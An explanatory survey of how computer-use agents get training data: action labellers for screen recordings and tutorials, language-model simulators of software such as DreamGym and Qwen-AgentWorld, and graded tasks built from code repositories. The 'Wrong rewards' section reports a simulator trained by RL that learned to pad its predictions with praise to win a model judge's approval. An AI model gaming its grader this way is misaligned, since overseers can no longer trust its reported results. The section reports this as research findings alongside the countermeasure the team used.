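Single key presses are hard to detect in screen recordings. Copying text, for example, changes nothing on the screen, so a labeller can infer that someone pressed Cmd+C only when the text appears somewhere else, which may be minutes later. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested its labeller on 23 hours of screen recordings with known inputs. The labeller found 80% of scrolls, 76% of clicks and 64% of typing, but only 8% of single key presses.

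*Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, an openly available labeller from p(doom), can miss or invent actions with no visual evidence, according to its documentation. It can also confuse Cmd with Ctrl because all its training recordings came from Macs.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that several actions can also have much the same result. For example, a person may save a file from a menu or with a keyboard shortcut. Confusing the two probably does little harm, since an agent that learns the alternative can still do the task. Missed actions matter more. If someone clicks a button and nothing happens, the labeller has nothing to detect, so the trajectory omits the failed attempt. Examples of failed attempts are already rare in action data.

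Labellers are also less accurate on programs outside their training data. Choi and colleagues trained one that correctly identified 61% to 86% of key presses in six games from its training data, but 48% and 28% in two new games. A hundred hours of recordings may therefore be enough for one game, but a labeller for all software needs recordings from a much broader range of programs.

### FDM-1 and the claim that data is no longer the limit

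In February 2026, Standard Intelligence presented FDM-1, a model for general computer use. Contractors supplied 40,000 hours of labelled recordings, about 20 times as many as for Video PreTraining. The company ran its labeller on 11 million hours of screen video and trained FDM-1 on a portion of it, but did not say how large that portion was.

The labeller starts with every action in a clip hidden and predicts them all at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, uses them to predict the rest, and repeats this until no actions are hidden. For example, an obvious paste can help it identify an earlier copy. FDM-1 itself predicts key presses and mouse movements directly from video, without written reasoning, and did not start from an existing language model. A compact encoding lets it process about an hour and 40 minutes of video at once, compared with six seconds for the Minecraft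 agent.

To check the labels, the company compared models trained on machine-labelled video with models trained on the contractors' recordings. The machine-labelled data gave better results for hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and manipulating interfaces. It also improved typing and verbal memory, but more slowly than the contractor data did. The company attributes this to labelling errors, which is consistent with the low detection rate for key presses in *VideoAgentTrek*. It ended the training runs on contractor data early because the data had begun to repeat. The larger, machine-labelled collection can therefore be better despite its errors, at least for skills that depend mainly on the mouse.

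Standard Intelligence concludes that computer use is now limited by computing power rather than data, and repeated this in *A Brief Fundraising Update*, which announced $75 million in new investment. If this is right, more training on the available video should keep making agents better at useful work. The company's results support this for basic control of a computer, since performance kept rising as it trained its models on more machine-labelled video.

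They don't yet support it for whole jobs. All the published scores come from the company's own tests, which are mostly short exercises such as typing, clicking on targets and memory games. One test covers computer-aided design, and the demonstrations include making a gear in a 3D modelling program and finding a bug in a mock banking app. The company gives no success rate for a complete office task and no score on a public benchmark. But it describes the model as the first with the long-context training needed to become a coworker in finance or engineering.

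More computing power also won't correct wrong labels or add missing subjects. The company says it may mix contractor data back in when it trains larger models, which suggests data quality still matters. The 11 million hours contain only what people chose to film. The post's examples are film editing, coding livestreams and video games, but few people publish videos of themselves filing expense reports in their employer's system.

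### From screens to cars and robots

Standard Intelligence also tested FDM-1 on a real car, which the model steered with the arrow keys through a web interface. After training on less than an hour of driving data, the model could make the turns around a block in San Francisco. At the start of this training, it chose correctly between left, right and no key 50% of the time. A comparison model with the same video encoder but no training on internet video did considerably worse and improved more slowly. This is some evidence that learning to use a computer helps with driving. However, the post doesn't report how often a person had to take over. Accuracy on single key presses is also a poor measure of driving, as the experiments on causal confusion in the previous section showed.

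The D2E project ran a more detailed test. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month. Choi and colleagues trained a labeller on these recordings for about $800 in computing costs and applied it to 1,055 hours of YouTube videos. They then trained one small model on 259 hours of the human recordings and another on those recordings plus the YouTube videos. Finally, they trained both for robot tasks and compared them with a model trained without game data.

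| Game data used before the robot training | Handling objects (simulated) | Navigation (simulated) | Picking up a cube (real arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 75.3% | 70% |
| Human recordings | 96.6% | 75.3% | 80% |
| Human recordings and machine-labelled video | 92.2% | 83.3% | 80% |

The machine-labelled video improved navigation but worsened object handling. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling depends on precise examples, while navigation depends more on planning. Each model made only 30 attempts on the real arm, so the difference between 70% and 80% is three attempts, which is too small to settle much.

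### Agents trained on software tutorials

Other teams have concentrated on tutorials, in which someone demonstrates a task and usually explains it. Their methods differ mainly in how they label the actions.

Lu and colleagues trained their labeller on 154 hours of screen recordings with logged inputs. One part of the labeller finds when an action happens and what type it is, and another works out where the person clicked or what they typed. They processed 39,000 YouTube videos and obtained 1.52 million steps. Reviewers checked 500 labels from tutorials the system had not seen and judged 65.8% correct.

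In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a labeller without recording anyone. A program browsed live web pages and stored about 600,000 of its own actions, each with the screen before and after, so every example had a correct label. The team then ran the labeller on 53,125 videos covering 69 applications. In their test, it got 91.7% of actions right, including the position or text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, got 70.5%. The test used pages from the same automated browsing, so accuracy on actual tutorials may well be lower. The 91.7% figure cannot be compared directly with the 65.8% above.

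*TongUI* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used illustrated articles as well as videos. A language model turned each tutorial's text or narration into a list of steps. An existing agent, UI-TARS, then received a screenshot and one step's description, and chose an action. Unlike an inverse dynamics model, UI-TARS didn't see the result. The tutorial supplies the task and the steps, but UI-TARS supplies the knowledge of where to click, so the method is partly distillation. It produced a million trajectories for more than 280 applications. Most have only one to three steps, partly because the team split a trajectory wherever UI-TARS failed to give a usable action.

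The table compares agents with and without the mined data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general model that handles text and images, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a version of the agent that already specialises in computer use. OSWorld-Verified and WindowsAgentArena measure how many desktop tasks an agent completes, while Mind2Web measures how many single steps it gets right on websites.

| Source of the mined data | Model | Benchmark | Without | With |
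|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 9.3% | 15.8% |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| Song and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 31.1% |
| Song and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 24.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mind2Web, new tasks | 5.0% | 53.4% |

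The last row looks the most impressive partly because the model without mined data had no special training for such tasks, so almost any relevant data would have helped. Zhang and colleagues also report results for a smaller version of Qwen with no special training, with training on an existing dataset called ShowUI, and with training on the tutorials. It scored 0.4%, 39.7% and 48.8% respectively on the same Mind2Web test, and 20.5%, 70.1% and 71.6% on a benchmark of phone tasks. The tutorials' advantage over ShowUI was therefore much smaller than their advantage over no special training.

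The result from Lu and colleagues is more informative, because both of their agents learned from the same human demonstrations and only one also learned from the videos. The score rose from 9.3% without video to 13.3% with half of the video data and 15.7% with all of it. The agent trained on video also did better when it was allowed 50 steps instead of 20, while the other stayed at 9.3%. Some of the gain may come from more training, since the agent without video was given no other data in place of the 26 billion tokens of video data.

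Wrong labels can make an agent worse. Song and colleagues, who compete with the TongUI team, relabelled their own videos with TongUI's method and trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the result. Its score fell from 27.3% to 23.8% on OSWorld-Verified and from 18.1% to 12.9% on WindowsAgentArena. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had produced the labels itself, so it was learning from its own mistakes. The general Qwen model did improve with these labels, from 1.9% to 5.4%.

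Models can also use a tutorial without training on it, by reading it as an example before they start a task. With relevant tutorials from *Watch and Learn*, Claude 4 Sonnet improved from 43.9% to 45.5% on OSWorld-Verified, and OpenAI's o3 from 21.8% to 24.3%. Showing o3 only the video frames had no effect. Adding the inferred actions raised its score to 23.0%, and adding written reasoning raised it to 24.3%. This is evidence that the labels contain something useful that models cannot easily get from the images. The gains are small, though, and the models are from 2025.

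### Larger collections and general models as labellers

In 2026, some teams replaced the specialised labeller with a strong general model. *Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) started with the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos. Automatic filters reduced these to 20 million candidates and then to 4.16 million videos, or about 300,000 hours. Google's Gemini 3 Pro identified the tasks, actions and reasons for them, then located each action in sharper images from the original video. This produced 12.7 million trajectories. In a manual check of 200 actions, more than 95% had the right details.

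With this data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 27.3% to 53.7% on OSWorld-G, a test of finding the right element on a screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a similar test with professional software, it rose from 26.8% to 41.9%. Zhang and colleagues measured 12.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro for the same model before training, so gains can only be compared within a single paper. Both tests measure only whether a model can find an element, which is a much narrower skill than completing a task.

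*T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) deals with a problem that more video doesn't solve. At the moment of a click, the cursor is already on the button, so a model can learn to find the cursor instead of the button. It then fails when it has to choose where to move the cursor itself. The team therefore uses an earlier frame, in which the cursor was somewhere else, and rejects videos whose makers marked the buttons with arrows or boxes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 infers the actions. Training on about 350,000 samples from just under 17,000 videos improved the results of a newer Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on desktop, web and phone benchmarks.

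With a general model, researchers don't need to record a labelled set for each project, but some of the information in the labels comes from the model's training. For example, Gemini 3 Pro may locate a program's export button using its training rather than the video. An improvement in a small agent trained on these labels therefore doesn't show how much the videos alone contributed. *VideoAgentTrek* has a similar problem, because GPT-5 wrote the reasoning in its trajectories.

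Labels can also help an agent learn how software behaves. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) trains the agent itself to infer actions from pairs of screens and to predict the next screen from an action before it learns from complete trajectories.

### Intentions and facts outside the recording

Even a perfect list of clicks doesn't show what someone was trying to do. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) deals with recordings of ordinary computer use in which the inputs are known but the tasks are not. A person may switch between several tasks, so the method has to sort the actions by task before it can describe each task's purpose and procedure. Recording employees' inputs directly, as Meta did, would not solve this problem.

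The Minecraft policy could not take instructions. Baker and colleagues tried adding the videos' captions to its training, but it then responded only weakly to requests. FDM-1 also learns mainly by predicting the next action, although its data includes about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, chiefly to prepare it for later training on instructions.

The tutorial projects reconstruct intentions more explicitly:

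- Lu and colleagues give GPT-5 the action, the screens before and after it, and the narration from about a minute on either side. GPT-5 then writes a short thought to place before the action.
- Song and colleagues take the video's title as a description of the task when they use a tutorial as an example, and have Gemini 2.5 Flash write the reasoning.
- Zhang and colleagues get the task and its steps from the narration or article, and UI-TARS writes a thought for each action.
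- Xiong and colleagues have Gemini 3 Pro watch up to four minutes at a time, together with its notes on earlier parts of the video, so that it can follow longer tasks.

In the experiments with tutorials as examples, adding written reasoning improved results by 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points compared with frames and actions alone. A model wrote this reasoning afterward, so it isn't a record of what the person thought, and it can be wrong even when it is plausible.

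Tutorials are also easier to interpret than recordings of most work, because their makers choose a task in advance and usually say aloud what they are doing. Lu and colleagues also restricted their search to clear recordings in English with captions. An employee filing an expense report seldom explains each step, and some reasons are missing from the recording, like the manager's phone call about the cost centre in the previous section. A language model asked to supply a missing reason can only guess, and an agent trained on many such guesses may learn to make up reasons instead of asking for the information it needs.

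## Experiments with language models as simulators

Training agents in real software is often slow, risky or impossible, so in 2025 several teams trained them on software responses that a language model wrote. They measured how well such a learned simulator replaces the real environment and how many real records it takes to build one.

### How a language model replaces an environment

Like DreamGym, most of these simulators generate the next state after each action, and often also grade the agent by generating the reward. No website or database runs behind the text, so if the agent has saved a date in an expense form, the simulator can only keep track of it by rereading the history.

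The simulating model gets much of its information about the environment from its prompt. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, includes a prompt for simulating a command-line terminal. The prompt contains a description of the job, the permitted actions, the machine's initial state, a few example exchanges and optional instructions for the current rollout. One set of these instructions specifies a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large software package downloads normally but then fails to unpack.

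The simulator makes up any information missing from its prompt. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from airline customer service. An agent requests a passenger's profile, but the prompt includes the passenger's reservation and not the profile, so the simulator writes one with a plausible email address, date of birth and credit card. This is harmless when any such details will do, but an invented refund rule could teach the agent the wrong procedure.

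### The components of DreamGym

Chen and colleagues at Meta presented DreamGym in November 2025. It consists of an experience model, a replay buffer and a task generator. Its theoretical guarantee is too loose to predict how well the system works, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

The experience model is the simulator, which reasons in writing about each action before it gives the result. The reward is 1 if the agent has completed the task at the final step, and 0 otherwise. In training, the model learns to reproduce both the explanation R\* that a stronger model wrote for each recorded step and the state s′ that actually followed, by minimising

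−log P(R\* | s, a, context) − log P(s′ | s, a, R\*, context)

The context consists of the history and the most similar past steps from the replay buffer, which starts with real records and grows as DreamGym adds simulated rollouts. If an agent attaches a receipt, for instance, the context can include what happened when other agents attached one. Because the buffer also contains simulated steps, a mistake in one could later serve as an example.

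The task generator is the same model with a different prompt. It writes variations of tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and chooses these tasks by the variance of their rewards over n attempts:

V = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

When rewards are 0 or 1, V is 0 if all attempts have the same result and peaks at 0.25 if half succeed. Two successes in eight attempts give a V of 0.19. A task with a V of 0 provides no training signal for Group Relative Policy Optimization, so the generator concentrates on tasks the agent can still learn from.

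Each component contributed to the results. Success on WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, fell from 63.9% to 59.2% without the replay buffer, to 57.3% without the task generator and to 55.8% without the written reasoning.

### DreamGym's results

Chen and colleagues tested DreamGym on three benchmarks: WebShop, ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) and 165 tasks selected from WebArena. The table gives success rates in the real benchmark environments after training with Group Relative Policy Optimization. A transition is one step, with the state before it, the action and the state after it.

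| Benchmark | Agent model | Imitation, 20,000 real transitions | RL, 80,000 real transitions | RL in simulation only | RL in simulation, then 5,000 real transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama 3.2 3B | 32.0% | 62.1% | 59.3% | 70.5% |
| WebShop | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5 7B | 32.9% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 72.1% |
| ALFWorld | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.7% | 65.3% | 62.1% | 65.0% |
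| ALFWorld | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8% | 79.8% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| WebArena | Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1% | 7.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| WebArena | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

On WebShop, simulated practice worked almost as well as real practice, and slightly better with Qwen. On ALFWorld, it did worse with all three models, especially Qwen, which scored 71.0% after simulated practice and 79.8% after real practice. The team also ran every test with a second RL method, Proximal Policy Optimization. Averaged over both methods, simulated practice alone scored 1.7 percentage points lower than real practice on WebShop and 5.6 points lower on ALFWorld.

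Agents trained in simulation and then on 5,000 real transitions, a sixteenth of the usual number, beat those trained entirely in the real environment in nine of the twelve comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld. This is the most useful result for developers with limited access to the real system.

The WebArena results need more caution. The paper's text gives success rates above 30%, but its results table shows about 9% to 15% for agents trained in DreamGym. With the smallest model, the rise from 7.3% to 13.3% is ten more tasks out of 165. Real practice was also at a disadvantage, because the team could run only four WebArena servers at a time and kept trajectories that had failed to execute or that WebArena's grader had misjudged. So the comparison shows that simulated practice can beat real practice when the real environment is barely usable for training.

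### The records behind "zero real data"

Chen and colleagues list the simulation-only agents as using no real data, but that figure counts only what the agents collected during RL, not the records used to train the simulator. Those records were 3,600 trajectories for WebShop (1,600 of them human demonstrations), 5,200 for ALFWorld, and the 4,800 mentioned earlier for WebArena. A typical trajectory has about ten steps, according to the paper, so each simulator was trained on roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real transitions, around half as many as the agents trained in the real environment used.

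This makes imitation a fairer comparison than it first appears, since both methods learn from existing records. On WebShop, agents trained in the simulator succeeded about twice as often as agents trained by imitation. On ALFWorld, the two methods did almost equally well. Imitation was slightly ahead with two of the three models, although it used fewer recorded steps and no explanations from a stronger model. Turning records into a simulator can therefore produce much better agents than imitating them, but it doesn't always.

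The simulator can also work with fewer records. Chen and colleagues varied its training data from 2,000 to 20,000 transitions. On WebShop, agents passed 50% success with an 8-billion-parameter simulator trained on 10,000 transitions, and reached about 55% with a 3-billion-parameter one trained on 20,000. On WebArena, a simulator already specialised in websites gave better results when records were few, with a success rate of around 13%, but the general 8-billion-parameter model caught up as its training data increased. Earlier training can therefore replace some of the records. All these amounts of data are small, but each simulator only had to cover one benchmark.

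### Simulators without special training

Li, Inan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, used an existing reasoning model as the simulator instead of training one. Their system, Simia, gives the model descriptions of the available tools, the rules of the domain, the expected format and one example trajectory. They used Simia in two ways.

In the first experiment, GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote whole trajectories, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the software's responses. A program then repaired formatting errors and discarded trajectories that used nonexistent tools. This process turned 76 office tasks into 30,000 trajectories. Qwen2.5-7B solved 19.2% of the harder OfficeBench tasks without training, 25.9% after imitating the 76 originals, and 42.6% after imitating the simulated trajectories. When the two sets were the same size, training on simulated trajectories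 worked about as well as training on real ones on OfficeBench and AgentBench, and better on τ²-Bench, a customer service test.

Much of this is distillation. The stronger models wrote the agent's decisions as well as the software's responses, so the results don't show how much the simulated responses contributed.

The second use gives clearer evidence about simulation, because the agent chose its own actions. o4-mini wrote the responses to those actions and decided at the end whether the agent had succeeded. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, had already been trained on simulated trajectories. It was trained further on tasks with one office application, then tested on tasks with two and three applications.

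| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Imitation, then RL in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then RL in simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Surprisingly, the simulator did better than the environment it imitated. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, suggests that they give more consistent signals than noisy real environments. An example from Li, Inan and colleagues points to a simpler explanation. When an agent made a scheduling error, the real software returned a short, fixed failure message, while o4-mini generated a message saying that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The simulator's feedback was partly instruction, and a better error message in the real software might have had the same effect. The test also covers only one model and one benchmark, so it is weak evidence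 that simulation is generally better.

### A matched comparison of real and simulated trajectories

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, using simulators trained for five text environments. One agent, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained by RL, collected 1,000 successful trajectories in the real environment and another 1,000 in the simulator. The team then trained new copies of the original model to imitate one set or the other, with identical settings. On SciWorld, a game of simple science experiments, the simulated set worked as well as the real one, and all 2,000 trajectories together worked better than either set alone. On WebShop, the simulated trajectories were also competitive with the real ones, and mixtures gave the steadiest gains.

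Using the same agent for both sets ensures that neither has the advantage of a stronger model making the decisions. It also makes the test fairly easy for the simulated data to pass, because an imitator learns to reproduce actions, and the same policy chose the actions in both sets. An error in a simulated response therefore matters only if it led that policy to act badly. The simulator also labeled which of its own rollouts had succeeded, so some of the 1,000 "successes" may have been failures.

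Producing the 1,000 simulated trajectories also required far more than 1,000 real ones, because the simulator was trained on 40,000 real trajectories for SciWorld and 70,000 for WebShop, all collected by GPT-4o. A developer with that many records could use them directly instead of building a simulator. One reason to build one anyway is that it can keep producing rollouts for new tasks and new policies after the real environment becomes unavailable.

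The amount of data needed depends on the environment. Accuracy in predicting the next state levelled off at around 20,000 trajectories for the three most rule-bound environments and at about 70,000 for WebShop. On StableToolBench, a collection of calls to many different online tools, accuracy was still rising at 160,000 examples.

### Drift over long rollouts

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and real use into differences in what an agent observes, which actions it can take, what those actions lead to and what reward it receives. Of these four, errors in the outcomes of actions are the ones that can build up over a rollout, as in the simulation lemma.

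Li, Wang and colleagues measured this by letting agents work in the simulator and then replaying their actions in the real environment. They divided the replays' success rate by the same agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that plans made in the simulator work as well as those made in the real environment. The table gives averages over seven agents for the simulator trained from Qwen2.5-7B.

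| Environment | Next states predicted exactly | Ratio of replayed to real success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 0.67 |

Long rollouts in the first three environments mostly stayed accurate. For TextWorld, this is partly because different wordings can describe the same state, so exact matching counts some correct predictions as errors. WebShop rollouts drifted much more, mainly because the simulator could not predict search results. Even there, many errors must have been harmless. If each step is right 79% of the time, fewer than one in ten ten-step rollouts will be right throughout, yet replayed plans succeeded two thirds as often as real ones.

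Starting WebShop rollouts with real search results almost removed the problem, raising GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator could handle the later pages once the search results supplied real products, so a developer may need to connect only the least predictable part of an environment to the real system.

Drift also depends on which agent is acting. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent than the one that collected the training data, had a ratio of only 0.16 on WebShop because it took actions that were rare in the simulator's training data. On SciWorld, its ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when the simulator was trained on trajectories from four different agents instead of GPT-4o alone, with the same total number of trajectories. RL poses a similar problem because the agent keeps trying new actions during training. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls the result "hallucination drift" and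 describes it as a recurring failure of RL in simulators.

### Invented facts and hidden errors

A simulated response may look right even when the situation behind it is wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models on 167 small software environments. Each model received all the stored data, the tool's code and the agent's request, and had to predict the tool's message and every change to the data.

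When nothing was supposed to change, the models were right in 98% to 100% of cases. They were right in 53% to 81% of cases with one change, 22% to 39% with two, and 1% to 6% with five. Accuracy was higher with seven changes, at 6% to 24%. In an expense system, submitting a report might change five things: its status, the employee's balance, the manager's queue, a budget and a log.

For four of the models, at least half of the failures with three or more changes came with a fully correct message. An agent would see "Report submitted" and have no sign that the simulator had the wrong balance until a later step depended on that balance.

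Some models also made up rules. In one case, an agent added three wildlife sightings, which the real program accepted. Three models rejected them for invalid latitudes, although values such as 38.75 are valid, and a fourth called them duplicates within one minute, although they were more than eleven days apart. In another case, a model refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the data in its prompt listed it as in progress. Turning on the models' reasoning mode helped little, and accuracy on actions that changed something stayed below 25%.

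These figures overstate the harm to training. A prediction counted as wrong if a single value differed, and 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes involved timestamps or generated codes, which no model could predict without running the program. Simulators like DreamGym's also only have to produce what the agent sees, not hidden data. But invented rejections do harm training, because they teach an agent to avoid actions that would have worked.

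### Wrong rewards

A simulator that also grades the agent can reward failed attempts. In TextWorld, Li, Wang and colleagues' simulator counted all of GPT-4o-mini's rollouts as successes, but only 69% succeeded when the team replayed the actions in the real game. On SciWorld, the simulator undercounted Claude Sonnet 4.5's successes, reporting a rate of 46% when the same actions succeeded 58% of the time in the real environment. These gaps combine errors in the simulated states with errors in the grading, but both would harm an agent trained on the rewards.

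*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which agents practised repeatedly in one unchanging simulator. As training continued, their training rewards kept rising but their performance on held-out tests fell. Developers therefore can't use the training reward to decide when to stop training, and need at least some tests in the real environment.

A simulator trained by RL can also hack its grader. The Qwen team had a language model judge their simulator's predictions, and the simulator learned to add phrases of praise, such as saying that an operation had completed "with all fields correctly populated". The team then based a tenth of the reward on exact checks by a program and told the judge which parts of a response had to match exactly. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) instead rewards a simulator according to how close in meaning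 its prediction is to the real next state, as measured by a separate model that turns text into numbers. The paper reports that this method was less open to hacking.

### Harder and longer tasks in 2026

The early tests used small agents on fairly simple benchmarks. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, from June 2026, covers terminals, programming, web search, phones, websites, desktops and calls to external tools. The team trained its simulators on more than 10 million real trajectories, which it gathered by running agents on its own machines, cleaning up public logs and reusing data from earlier models.

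Even with so much data, the simulation was far from exact. On a test that compares predictions with real responses, the largest simulator scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Factual accuracy was the weakest aspect, and web search was the weakest domain, at 37.8. A terminal mostly follows rules that a model can learn, but search results depend on what is on the web that day.

The team then trained agents in the simulator and tested them in real environments. On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step tasks across 32 applications, the success rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5% after training with ordinary simulation. It rose to 36.1% when the simulator also received detailed instructions for each task. On MCPMark, a similar benchmark with 127 tasks, the rate rose from 21.5% to 24.6% with ordinary simulation and to 33.8% with instructions.

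These instructions came from real trajectories in which strong agents had solved comparable tasks, so real environments supplied much of the simulator's information. The instructions described permissions, the hidden contents of databases and the final state that counted as success, which the simulator would otherwise have had to invent. They also specified difficulties for it to create, such as temporary errors or results spread over several pages. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of more accurate responses and harder practice, so the gain may come from either or both.

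For web search, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of made-up facts, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029. The database fixed the correct answers in advance, so the simulator did not have to judge them. Because the facts existed nowhere else, the agent couldn't answer from memory and wouldn't carry false beliefs about real products into later work.

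On WideSearch, a test of collecting information from the real web, practice with a simulated search engine raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3. In a comparison over the first 60 training steps, practice with a live search engine reached only 45.6. The simulated result pages were designed to give incomplete answers, so the agent learned to open the linked pages. By the end of the comparison, it opened pages four times per task, while the agent trained on live search opened them 1.5 times. A much stronger agent with 397 billion parameters gained less, from 70.1 to 74.0.

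In the fictional worlds, the agent learned how to search but learned nothing about actual products. Many skills don't depend on facts about a particular environment, and even a simulator with the wrong facts can provide good practice for them.

### Transfer to other domains

So far, skills learned in one simulated environment carry over mainly to similar ones, so a few good simulators may not be enough. Chen and colleagues found that agents trained in a simulated WebShop did better on WebArena than agents trained on WebArena by imitation, and the same was true in the other direction. Performance dropped sharply when they moved agents from either web benchmark to the household tasks of ALFWorld.

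Simulators themselves seem to transfer better. The Qwen team used RL to train one model to simulate only terminals. Its score rose by 14.2 points for terminals, 11.5 for programming tools and 11.8 for web search. The finished simulator could also handle a kind of environment that was missing from its training. The team used a small number of real trajectories from OpenClaw, a platform for personal assistants that manage files, email and calendars, to make 4,000 simulated tasks of up to 50 turns. Practice on them raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the benefit depended on the special training and the records behind it.

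### Prediction as a skill for the agent

A model that can predict an environment can also help an agent without producing any training data. In WebShop a purchase is final, so Li, Wang and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and continue shopping if the simulation predicted failure. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 36.7% with up to 50 checks. GPT-4-turbo did better with a lower limit, improving from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks but only to 25.6% with up to 50.

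Another option is to train the agent itself to predict the next state of its environment. The Qwen team used RL to train a model only on this prediction task, without having it act. Afterwards it solved 39.6% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 33.3%, and 67.9% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 64.5%. It also improved on three benchmarks from domains outside this training. When it wrote down what it expected a terminal command to do, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

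This seems to conflict with the finding by Singhal and colleagues that predicting tool replies made their agent worse, but the methods differ. Their model learned to reproduce the replies word for word while it was also learning to act, whereas the Qwen model reasoned about each response before predicting it and was rewarded mainly for content. The Qwen team's comparison also lacks an agent with the same amount of RL on some other task, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than from learning to predict.

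## Experiments with environments built as software

A programmed environment responds consistently to whatever an agent tries, but someone has to supply the software, the tasks and a grader. For programming work, public code repositories often contain all three. For other work, researchers have generated small worlds from rules or had language models write copies of websites, then tested how well agents trained in these environments perform elsewhere.

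### How a bug fix becomes a graded task

Suppose a programmer discovers that an expense system accepts reports without a receipt. The programmer corrects the code and adds a test, which submits such a report and expects the system to refuse it. The repository keeps the code from before and after this change, and that is enough to build a practice task:

1. Restore the old version and install everything it needs to run.
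2. Run the tests on both versions. The new test fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code, so it can show whether an agent has solved the problem. Tests that pass on both versions can show whether the agent has broken something else.
3. Write a description of the problem that doesn't give away the solution.
4. Let an agent work on the old version, then run both groups of tests. The agent scores 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

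Unlike most records, a repository contains the program itself, so the tests can also score a fix that the programmer never considered.

*SWE-Next* (2026) describes this procedure for merged pull requests, using test results instead of human labels to check each task. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), by a developer of language models, adds the requirement that the programmer's solution pass the tests and an empty solution fail them, which removes changes that the tests don't cover. After further filtering for popularity and code quality, the developer kept between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks out of about 236,000 commits (saved sets of changes).

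Many repositories lack a working installation, tests or a usable problem description. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from 6 million pull requests in 5,200 Python repositories and used three language-model agents to supply what was missing. The first agent reads a project's documentation, installs the project and works through the error messages until it runs. The second writes tests, runs them and revises them. The third writes the problem description, because programmers usually describe a change after making it and may reveal the solution. The description also has to name any new function that the tests call, since a solver couldn't be expected to guess the name.

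The team built fresh installations for at most ten pull requests per repository and tried the others in whichever installation was closest in time. This produced 100,000 tasks, or one for every 60 pull requests. The median task requires the agent to change three files and make two failing tests pass. These tasks are already partly synthetic, since people wrote the code and the fix while models wrote the descriptions and many of the tests.

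To test the data, Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt 25,000 of the tasks, then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 71,498 of its trajectories. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22% to 64%, though some of that gain is distillation from DeepSeek. The method also works for languages other than Python. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments built from real issues in nine programming languages.

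### Real bugs and manufactured ones

New fixes appear only as fast as programmers make them, so several teams have tried to create bugs themselves. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relied on people for every part of a task. *R2E-Gym* (2025) uses real commits, but according to a comparison in *FrogNano* (2026), a model writes the description by working backward from the code change and the test results. R2E-Gym contains over 8,000 tasks, according to *SWE-TRACE* (2026). *SWE-smith* (2025) instead puts new bugs into working code.

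| Dataset | Tasks | Bug or change | Description | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Real | By people | By people |
| R2E-Gym | Over 8,000 | Real | By a model | Existing or generated |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | Manufactured | By a model | Existing |
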